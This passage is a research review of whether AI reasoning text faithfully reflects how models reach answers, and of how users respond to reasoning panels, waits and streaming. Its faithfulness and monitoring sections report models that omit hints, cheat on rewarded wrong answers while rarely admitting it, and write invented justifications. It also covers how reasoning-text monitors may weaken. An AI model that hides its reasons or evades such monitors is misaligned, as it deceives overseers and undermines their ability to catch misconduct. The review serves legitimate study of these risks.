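Researchers can test faithfulness without human readers by adding something that influences a model's answer and checking whether the reasoning text mentions it. In April 2025, Anthropic published such an experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint had influenced the answer, they checked whether the reasoning text cited the hint as a reason.

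Claude's reasoning text mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1's did so 39% of the time. For the group that included hints with a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because the texts that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it.

Anthropic also tried to make the reasoning text more faithful by training an earlier version of Claude on harder maths and coding problems, where it would need that text more. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their reasoning text mentioned it less than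 2% of the time. The text often contained an invented argument for the wrong answer.

These figures describe two models from early 2025, and results from later tests are more varied. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

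Several tests of DeepSeek R1 have produced very different results. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* used hints like Anthropic's and reported that R1 described their influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

| Test of DeepSeek R1 | How often the reasoning text acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39% |
| *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* | 59% |
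| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with a keyword search and then a panel of three models | 94.8% |

Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, that the model may have changed, and that the judges used different criteria. The last two rows of the table support the point about criteria because they come from the same reasoning texts. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on what the professor thought. For the professor hints across all 12 models, the keyword method gave 97.3% and the judge 53.9%. A text can mention a hint and then present the answer as independent reasoning. No single percentage therefore describes how faithful R1 is, and Anthropic's 25% should not be generalized to all reasoning models.

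Young's results also don't show how faithful the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are. These products show users summaries, so outside researchers who test the displayed text would be measuring the summary as well as the model.

One of Young's results partly supports the forum users. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reports that the hint appeared in the reasoning text but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases. So the users were right that raw text often contains relevant information the answer leaves out. The evidence doesn't establish that the models are suppressing it, as Young describes. Training shapes the answer to present a solution, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question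 will leave out most of what came before it.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

The main objection to hint experiments is that they treat an omission as a false account. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. A reasoning text that doesn't mention the professor may be incomplete but still describe steps the model used. For example, the hint might lead the model to write an argument for answer A, and the model might then use that argument to reach its answer.

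The researchers first repeated the standard result with three small models, where the hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those texts with three dots. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to the original answer. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting the figure reached 60%. Further tests confirmed that some of a hint's effect on the answer passed through reasoning text that never mentioned the hint.

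This is good evidence that the text helped produce the answer and wasn't just added after the model had settled on one. It is weaker evidence that the text explained the answer because, as the whiteboard example shows, words can be necessary to a process without describing it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many reasoning texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would mention the hint. If $c$ of $n$ sampled texts mention it, the chance for that question is

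$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With 16 attempts, this rose to nearly 90% for Google's small model gemma-3-4b-it and the professor hint. The researchers think the increase suggests that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because the model can mention the hint but often doesn't.

But a user normally reads only one attempt. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it about 90% of the time. Even with repeated sampling, the reasoning text hardly ever mentioned two less conspicuous kinds of hint, an answer placed in the question's metadata and black squares marking an option. Zaman and Srivastava show that an omission doesn't prove the rest of the text false, but a reader who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer may still be missing the deciding reason.

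### Reasoning text as evidence of misconduct

Reasoning text can help safety researchers find out whether a model is cheating or planning something harmful, even if the text records only part of the model's computation. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers should read reasoning text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

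The relevant property is monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a text may leave out most of what produced an answer and still contain a sentence that reveals a forbidden shortcut. To look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, AISI uses an automated monitor that reviews the model's actions together with its reasoning.

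Reasoning text can be useful even when it is unreliable. Suppose a model's reasoning text mentions misconduct in 25% of the cases where it occurs, and a monitor wrongly finds a mention in 1% of innocent cases. A mention then multiplies the odds of misconduct by 25 (0.25 divided by 0.01), while the absence of a mention lowers them only to about 76% of what they were (0.75 divided by 0.99). These numbers are invented, but whenever omissions are common and false alarms are rare, a mention is much stronger evidence of misconduct than its absence is of good behaviour.

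Hint experiments have produced conflicting results on how often models admit to using information they shouldn't have. In Young's tests, models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than any others, with a rate of 79.4% for answers obtained through unauthorized access. Anthropic found a rate of 19% for R1 on similar hints. The wording may explain the difference, since Young's hint explicitly told the model to use the information, while Anthropic's left the choice to the model. A model told to use an answer key has little reason to leave it out of its reasoning. Anthropic's version is closer to the misconduct that monitors look for, and so is its experiment that rewarded models for cheating, in which they rarely mentioned the cheating in their reasoning text.

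Anthropic notes that the questions in its hint experiments were too easy to require written reasoning, and that a model may be unable to hide its real reasons on harder tasks. This is the best argument for expecting monitors to do better in practice than in those experiments, but it depends on models continuing to need the text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how much they can control what they write. Better base models and some design changes increased the ability to reason without writing, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the writing. OpenAI calls both imperfect measures, but expects models' reasoning text to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill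 and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's own testing that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A person reading a reasoning panel has much less information than these monitors, which can compare the reasoning text with a full record of the model's actions. The forum user who found a sentence calling them "clearly wrong" was right to discount the praise that followed. But praise may be just as empty when no such sentence appears, and if the panel shows only a summary, the summarising model may have left the sentence out.

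## Experiments that show or hide the reasoning

Readers are bad at working out which sentence in a reasoning text led to which, but they might still learn something useful from it, such as when to believe the answer. Experimenters can test this by giving everyone the same answers but showing only some people the reasoning. If the reasoning helps, the people who see it should accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

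Researchers call this appropriate reliance: accepting a system's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Let $R$ be the share of right answers that people accept, and $W$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. If a fraction $a$ of the system's answers is right, the share of answers that people judge correctly is

$$aR + (1-a)(1-W).$$

If people accept right answers at rate $R$ and wrong answers at rate $W$, the gap $R - W$ measures how well they tell the two apart. A perfect judge has $R = 1$ and $W = 0$. People who can't tell right answers from wrong ones have $R = W$, whether they are trusting or suspicious. An explanation that raises $R$ and $W$ equally only makes people more willing to agree.

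### Explanations before reasoning models

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make a system's decisions understandable to people, had run many user studies before reasoning models existed. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied how much of a music recommender the explanations covered and how accurately they described it. More complete explanations gave people better mental models, and completeness mattered more than accuracy. The researchers could write a complete explanation because they knew how their recommender worked, but nobody can yet write one for a large language model.

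Empty explanations can also win users' trust. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave some users of a nutrition app "placebic" explanations, which are phrased as reasons but carry no information. These users reported about as much trust as users who got real explanations. The study was small and relied on self-reported trust, so it doesn't show whether users would have followed bad advice.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied how explanations affect people's decisions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of this work, explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations whether or not the AI was right. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld later argued that an explanation improves people's decisions only when it lets them check the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't.

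Reasoning text might do better than these older explanations. It often includes working that a reader can check, and it can include doubts and false starts that might show the answer is shaky. But it is also long and fluent, so people may simply find it convincing.

### Agreement when the user knows more than the AI

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 new candidates. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct one.

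For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the others in the formula that determined the correct decision. The experimenters told participants that the AI did not have this rating. They had chosen the formula so that people who saw all three ratings would be more accurate than the AI.

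One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. The other two watched either one or three paragraphs of reasoning appear word by word. When people and the AI had the same information, final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time without reasoning, 90.0% with one paragraph and 90.7% with three. When people had the extra rating, the corresponding figures were 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7%.

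The participants used the extra rating, since all three groups agreed with the AI less once they had it. But agreement fell less in the groups that saw reasoning, and the length of the reasoning made almost no difference. The effect is reliable but modest, since four percentage points over 20 candidates is less than one extra agreement per person. The control group's spinner strengthens the design because it means the word "thinking" alone can't explain the difference.

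Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 points with one paragraph and 15.0 points with three. However, they also report that showing reasoning slightly raised accuracy in the first phase, and a higher starting point would shrink the improvement even if final accuracy were the same. So the crowding out is probably real but smaller than these differences suggest.

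A bigger problem with treating this as a test of reasoning text is that participants didn't see the raw text. Chen and colleagues introduce such text as full of self-checks and signs of uncertainty, which might help people notice a doubtful answer. But it was too long to show, so they had a model rewrite it. For the three-paragraph version, they told the model to give "THREE alternative reasons that support the final decision", in the first person, as though the writer were still working things out. That would remove most signs of doubt, so participants read a case for the recommendation written in the style of reasoning. The experiment shows that such a text makes people somewhat more likely to agree, even when they have important information that the AI lacks. It is weaker evidence about raw text.

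Another experiment suggests that people do respond to signs of doubt when an explanation contains them. Rebholz, Koop and Hütter, in *Conversational User Interfaces*, gave people numerical estimation tasks along with advice from ChatGPT. Some participants saw only a number, some also saw an explanation, and some could ask for one. Researchers usually measure the weight of such advice as

$$\frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

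Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.6. According to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, a magazine article describing the experiment, people gave the advice more weight when they received an explanation and when they could ask for one. They gave it less weight when the explanation hinted that the advice might be poor.

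The article interprets this using the term "theory of machine", which means a person's beliefs about how an intelligent system works, what information it uses and what it can do. On this view, people treat an explanation as evidence about the system and adjust their beliefs. That is plausible, but the experiment measured how much people changed their estimates, so their beliefs are inferred. Giving advice more weight helps only if the advice is good, so people's sensitivity to hints of poor quality helps them only when bad advice comes with such hints.

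### How many wrong answers people accept

An experiment has to report results for right and wrong answers separately to show whether reasoning text informs people or just persuades them. Palod and colleagues did this with DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who would understand the language of the problems but mostly couldn't solve them. Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

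The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw R1's full reasoning text. A third saw a summary of that text, written by a different model. The last two groups saw explanations that another model had written afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments on both sides.

In one problem, participants had to judge R1's value for the integral

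$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx = \frac{\pi^2}{4}-2.$$

R1's answer was right. In its reasoning text, R1 uses a symmetry trick, checks whether the trick is always valid, and proves that it is. The summary includes the trick but not the check. The arguments against the answer mention possible mistakes, such as misapplying the symmetry, but R1 made none of them.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted ($R$) | Wrong answers accepted ($W$) | Gap ($R - W$) |
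|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Answer and summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that reasoning text is "persuasive but not informative". People who saw the reasoning text accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. If the text had only persuaded them, they would have accepted more of both. The gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large with reasoning text as with arguments on both sides, the format the paper recommends as the only one that really helps.

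Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, but they lead to the same conclusion. It reports recall, which is another name for $R$, and precision, the share of accepted answers that were right. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

$$W = R \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

This gives about 53% for the answer alone, 55% with reasoning text, 58% with a one-sided explanation and 47% with arguments on both sides. The two-point rise with reasoning text is still much smaller than the rise from 61% to 76% this table shows for right answers.

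The paper's claim seems to depend partly on a measure called false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Its introduction says that reasoning text significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in its results, false trust fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with reasoning text, and all four kinds of explanation lowered it. Palod and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that false trust was highest with the answer alone, and suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject could not judge a bare answer. That is reasonable, but it implies that the reasoning text gave them something to judge by.

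The paper's significance tests compare each group with the one that saw arguments on both sides, so none compares reasoning text with the answer alone. People who saw a one-sided explanation accepted significantly more wrong answers than those who saw both sides ($p = 0.017$), but the difference for reasoning text could easily be chance ($p = 0.14$). Compared with seeing both sides, accuracy was significantly lower with the answer alone ($p = 0.032$) and practically identical with reasoning text ($p = 0.93$). Even the significant results are fragile. They come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems, and when the paper compares the groups' accuracy directly, the interval runs from 2.6 points in favour of the answer alone to 17.0 points in favour of arguments on both sides.

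We can roughly estimate the missing comparison by treating every judgment as independent. The 95% interval for the effect of reasoning text on acceptance is then an increase of about 2 to 28 points for right answers, and anywhere from a 14-point decrease to a 14-point increase for wrong ones. These intervals are probably too narrow, because each person judged several answers. The rise for right answers is therefore fairly likely to be real, but the experiment can't rule out a substantial rise for wrong answers too. The improvement of about 15 points in telling right answers from wrong ones could also be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning text misleads people, or firmly show that it informs them.

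Half of the answers were wrong by design, which made the experiment more sensitive, but current chatbots are wrong much less often on ordinary questions. If a share $a$ of answers is right, and people accept right answers at rate $R$ and wrong ones at rate $W$, they judge $aR + (1-a)(1-W)$ of the answers correctly. With 90% of answers right and the experiment's acceptance rates, that would be 59% with the answer alone, 66% with arguments on both sides and 72% with reasoning text. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90% correctly. These figures are not predictions, because people would surely trust such a system more. But they show that the best format depends on how often the system is wrong, and that rejecting right answers can cause more misjudgments than accepting wrong ones.

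Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with reasoning text and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they already knew the answer, they judged 63.6% correctly with the text and 80.0% without it. The second comparison involves few judgments, so it is only suggestive, but the text could plausibly have distracted people who could already check the answer themselves.

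### Whether readers notice a flaw

Some experiments test whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning, since a reader can accept a right answer for bad reasons. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgment each. A model was given a picture with a short description, reasoned step by step, and called the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. In three quarters of the conditions, the experimenters had edited the reasoning so that it left out an important step, contradicted itself, or mentioned something that wasn't there.

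Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the texts with no planted error. Participants overlooked most missing steps, though they reported errors in those texts more often than in texts with no planted error.

The experimenters first asked "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?", which would prompt people to look for one. Chatbot users aren't asked this, so they probably notice less. But some participants may have noticed a missing step and not considered it a "factual or logical error", in which case the experiment underestimates how many missing steps people notice.

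Missing steps matter most for the reasoning panels in actual products, because they are the flaw people are most likely to meet there and the one they are worst at noticing. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six models. The hints that models fail to mention in faithfulness tests are also omissions, and summaries leave things out by design.

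Park and colleagues also say that people trust a model when they agree with its verdict, regardless of flaws in its reasoning. Ratings of agreement and trust did rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.82, but "regardless" is too strong, because flaws also reduced trust, at least when the question had prompted people to look for them. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 3.23 for reasoning without a planted error, 2.86 with a missing step, 2.33 with a contradiction and 2.22 with an invented detail. Even the drop for a missing step was significant.

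The wording of the reasoning had a separate effect. The experimenters made some texts sound more certain, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", and others less certain, with words such as "might". Compared with neutral wording, confident wording reduced the odds that people would report an error by almost 40%, but hardly changed how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the model, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect. People and AI models can easily make a text sound more certain when they summarize it, by removing its hesitations.

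The layout of the reasoning can also make errors harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5. They used only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, and planted one error in some of the texts. When participants looked for the faulty step, they found it 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step text, 90.5% when the text divided the problem into smaller ones, and only 57.1% when it set out a plan and then carried it out. The plan may have made the error harder to locate by giving readers two places to look for it.

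Lim and colleagues also found that the formats people preferred led to more false alarms. Participants wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct plain texts, compared with 19.2% of those with a plan and 20.8% of those with smaller problems. But only 50 people took part, and each judged one text per format in this task, which sometimes contained an error. The percentages match 2 out of 26, 5 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, so each preferred format misled only three more people than plain text did. The preferences were just as close, with 13 votes for the format with a plan and 11 for plain text. The large difference in finding the faulty step is stronger evidence than the false alarms or the preferences.

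The plain texts in this experiment averaged about four steps. They are much closer to the worked solution in an ordinary answer than to the raw text of a reasoning model, which can run to thousands of words. A reader who can find a mistake in four steps may be unable to find one in hundreds.

### Text that is easier to read

Readers in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* rated summaries above R1's raw reasoning text, which gives companies a good reason to show summaries. With 25 readers for each kind of text, summaries scored 4.55 out of 5 on whether readers understood the reasoning, and the raw text scored 3.46. Summaries also scored better on mental effort (2.87 versus 4.65) and frustration (2.04 versus 4.58), where lower is better. These differences are large, but the paper doesn't test them for significance. Its tests compared raw text only with correct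 explanations that a program had generated from the facts.

Unlike these participants, those in the experiment by Palod and colleagues had to decide whether an answer was right. They also found reasoning text the least helpful of the four kinds of explanation. They said it helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 64.0% for summaries. Yet they judged answers at least as accurately with the reasoning text as with the summary. People's ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor predictor of how accurately they will judge the answer with it.

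The difficulty of raw text may even help people spot wrong answers. When participants found the text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers in the second group were wrong, so an unhelpful text was a weak sign of a wrong answer. A summary that tidies up a confused text may remove that sign. But participants rated the text after judging the answer, so some of them may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

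Two attempts to make reasoning text more readable had different results, probably because they measured different things. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned raw reasoning text into interactive diagrams that show its main stages and let the reader open any part in full. In a test with 18 people, the diagrams helped participants describe the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort than the raw text did. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people judged answers to mathematical word problems. Participants found rewritten reasoning more useful and easier to use than the standard kind, but it did not significantly change their trust, how accurately they judged the answers, or how likely they were to correct them.

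Clearer presentation can help people understand what a text says without helping them judge the answer. A diagram also can't restore what the text left out. Felder and colleagues don't say how accurately the text reflects the model's underlying process.

### Text that plays no part in the answer

The one-sided explanation in the experiment by Palod and colleagues shows how easily people mistake a text for a record of the process. A different model wrote it after R1 had answered, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, so it played no part in producing that answer. Yet participants said in 83.0% of cases that it helped them understand how R1 got there, far more often than for the text R1 had generated before answering. The interface probably encouraged this, since the researchers asked whether "the AI reasoning" had helped and didn't tell participants that a second model was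 involved. Product summaries can create the same confusion, because a second model writes them too.

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, built a "thinking" panel with almost no reasoning in it, in effect a placebic explanation. They asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. For two of the three groups, a panel appeared for five seconds before the advice and displayed a sentence or two about the chatbot's aims. One version promised empathy and support, and the other expert guidance based on evidence. The third group saw no panel. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote the panel's text and the advice from separate prompts, and the prompt for the advice was the same in all three groups.

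On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw the emotional version of the panel rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 49.1, compared with 39.2 for the expert version and 35.2 without a panel. They also found the chatbot warmer than participants who saw no panel did. The expert version raised a score called "understanding and trust" from 61.7 to 71.6. Neither version had a significant effect on ratings of competence.

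The trust result is weaker than its name suggests, because only one of the four questions behind the score was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the participant's goals, needs and intentions. The group without a panel also had no five-second pause, and a delay alone can affect people's opinions. The emotional version's advantage over the expert version is better evidence that the words mattered, because both groups had a panel and the same pause. However, that difference was only just significant ($p = 0.047$).

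In their comments, participants used the panel to explain the chatbot. One felt the chatbot had been "deliberating my circumstances". Another, who saw the expert version, said the visible thoughts "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The panel had only stated an aim. It gave no sign that the chatbot had consulted any source, and the aim did not affect the prompt that produced the advice.

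Some participants used the panel as a mental model of the chatbot, and it led them to wrong predictions. After reading that the chatbot meant to be empathetic, they expected empathetic advice but got the same neutral suggestions as everyone else. One liked the answer but found it too shallow, because the "thinking" had led them to expect something more personal. Others called the display of sympathy fake or patronising, or complained that it took too long.

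## Experiments and usage data on waiting and streaming text

Chatbot users wait for an answer to begin and then watch it stream, even without a "thinking" panel like the one Cox and colleagues built. They may draw conclusions about the model from the wait and the speed of the text.

### Three readings of time

Some people take speed as a sign of competence. The designers of compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare chatbots, thought faster answers might seem "more fluent or reliable". *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) quotes them and traces similar ideas in earlier research. Emir Efendić and colleagues, for example, found in 2020 that people judged an algorithm's predictions as less accurate when they came slowly. People took the slowness as a sign of effort, but they didn't count the effort in the algorithm's favor because they thought prediction should be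 easy for it.

Others take delay as a sign of deliberation and expect a better answer after a longer wait. This reading draws on the effort heuristic, a term from Justin Kruger and colleagues, who reported in 2004 that people rated a poem or painting more highly when told it had taken longer to make. That finding is now less certain, because a 2023 attempt to repeat two of the experiments had mixed results, according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

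The third reading is that people give credit for work they can see. Buell and Norton (2011) named this effect in *The Labor Illusion*. On their account, the display of work matters, and a longer wait adds nothing by itself.

There is also an explanation that involves no belief about the machine at all. Text that arrives at a comfortable pace may simply be easier to read. The four explanations predict different things about how people will judge the same answer:

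| Explanation | Longer wait before the first word | Whole answer at once instead of streamed | Slower streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as competence | Worse | At least as good | Worse |
| Delay as deliberation | Better | Worse | Better |
| Credit for visible work | No better, since nothing is visible | Worse | No better |
| Easier reading | No difference | Worse | Best near a comfortable reading pace |

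### Visible work on a travel website

Buell and Norton asked 266 people to search for a flight on a simulated travel website. Some got results at once. Others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw either a progress bar alone or a progress bar with a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching. Everyone then saw the same flights. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Longer waits tended to lower the ratings, with or without the list.

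In a second experiment, 118 people used an instant site and a slow one, then chose between them. When the slow site displayed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

People's beliefs about the amount of work did not explain the effect. In a third experiment, some participants learned beforehand that the site would search 100 sites, then saw only the progress bar for 30 seconds. They guessed that it had searched 53 sites on average, while people who watched the search guessed 28. Yet those who watched valued the service more (5.13 compared with 4.49). Buell and Norton conclude that visible work makes people feel that the company has made an effort for them, and that they respond with something like gratitude. Their statistical analysis fits this account, but their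 questions about effort also covered the site's thoroughness and expertise, which people who already thought the site was good would rate highly.

Showing a service's work could also make people value it less. On a simulated dating site, people who received an unattractive match after 15 seconds valued the service at 3.23 if they had seen only a progress bar and 2.47 if they had watched it search. Users might likewise value a chatbot less if it displays a long effort and then gives a plainly bad answer. Unlike an unattractive match, however, a wrong answer often goes unnoticed, and the display could then still make users value the chatbot more.

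### The wait before the first word

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested how people judge a chatbot that takes longer to start answering. They gave 240 US adults, all regular users of AI assistants, three short writing or advice tasks to do with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant had the same wait before every answer, either 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the text then streamed at 25 tokens a second. During the wait, the screen showed a pulsing cursor and no "thinking" label. The software held back the model's answer until the time was up, so a longer wait did not mean the model had done more work.

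On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 compared with 6.19). The delay had no significant effect on trust, or on how often people sent new prompts or copied text. Because there were seven ratings to compare, one or two might differ by chance. The thoughtfulness result ($p = 0.007$) would only just remain significant after a standard correction for seven tests, and the usefulness result ($p = 0.028$) would not.

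Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That rule allowed 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the fastest group and 4 seconds in the slowest, so it may have removed different kinds of people from each group, for example more people with poor connections from the fastest.

The researchers asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it had affected them. Of these, 43 (31%) described the AI as thinking or processing, 63 (45%) said the delay had made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem. According to the abstract, participants attributed delays to AI deliberation, but only 18% of the full sample did so in writing, and the question had offered "thoughtfulness" as an example of what to mention.

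One participant assumed that the AI "was taking a little time to generate" because its answers contained so much information. But the length of a streamed answer should not delay its first word, since the answer can begin to appear before the rest has been generated. The participant's explanation would make sense for a program that delivers the whole answer at once.

These comments are also a poor guide to why the ratings differed. Participants who waited 2 seconds gave lower ratings, and only about 27% of them noticed any delay. They may have felt that such quick answers could not involve much thought, but the researchers asked about delay, not speed. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a very quick start makes answers seem slightly less thoughtful, and weaker evidence that this happens because people take a wait as a sign of deliberation.

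### The speed of the text

Text can appear on the screen at a different speed from the one at which the model generates it. *Andes* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that holds surplus text on the user's device and releases it at the user's reading speed, while the server works on other people's requests. The researchers assume that text arriving faster than people can read doesn't improve their experience. Users of such a system who judged the model's speed by the pace of the words would be mistaken, because the software sets that pace.

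Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, tested whether the speed at which AI text appears affects how people judge it. They asked 297 people to imagine writing a story or a business document with an AI tool. Each person saw the tool continue ten passages. The continuations appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or at 600 words a minute but backwards or with the characters in random order. The researchers had prepared all the text in advance and paired it with the speeds at random, so they predicted no difference in perceived quality.

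They found a small one. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2:

| How the text appeared | Quality | Comfort | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (160 words a minute) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Medium (600) | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| Fast (6,000) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Backwards (600) | 0.67 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Random order (600) | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.01 |

When text appeared in the normal order, trust did not differ significantly between the three speeds. But some participants' comments treated the way text appeared as a quality of the writing. One found that the faster versions "often lacked depth", and another that the random version "had a lot more creativity to it". A third enjoyed the slow version because it gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which suggested an accurate response. This person evidently recognised the illusion but was still influenced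 by it.

Every participant saw all five styles and knew they differed, which may have encouraged people to look for differences in the text as well. Many also explained their preferences more simply, saying they liked to read along as the words appeared. The five styles ranked in the same order for quality and comfort.

The ratings of the backwards and random styles are hard to reconcile with the theory that people reward visible work. Both styles showed the tool producing text for as long as the medium style did, yet participants rated their quality below that of the fast style, which showed almost no work. Visible activity is therefore not enough if it interferes with reading. However, one participant thought these two styles looked like errors, and people may not give credit for work that seems to be going wrong.

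### Stored answers on a French chatbot site

The best evidence outside the laboratory comes from compar:IA. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one of them or declare a tie. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a new one.

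The programmers meant the replays to look like ordinary streaming, but the server shortened the pauses between pieces of text. Half of the replays finished within 0.3 seconds, while the median fresh answer took 4.3 seconds. This accidentally created a randomised experiment on whether people prefer to see an answer appear gradually.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the data to estimate how much a replay changed an answer's chance of winning. Let $W$ be 1 if the left-hand answer won and 0 if it lost, and let $R_L$ and $R_R$ be 1 if the left or right answer was a replay and 0 if it was fresh. In simplified form, their equation is

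$$W = \beta\,(R_L - R_R) + \text{adjustments} + \text{error}.$$

The bracket is 1 when only the left answer was a replay, −1 when only the right one was, and 0 when the site delivered both the same way. The adjustments control for the prompt, the pair of models and the week. In 1,005 votes that picked a winner, $\beta$ was −25.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −34 to −17.

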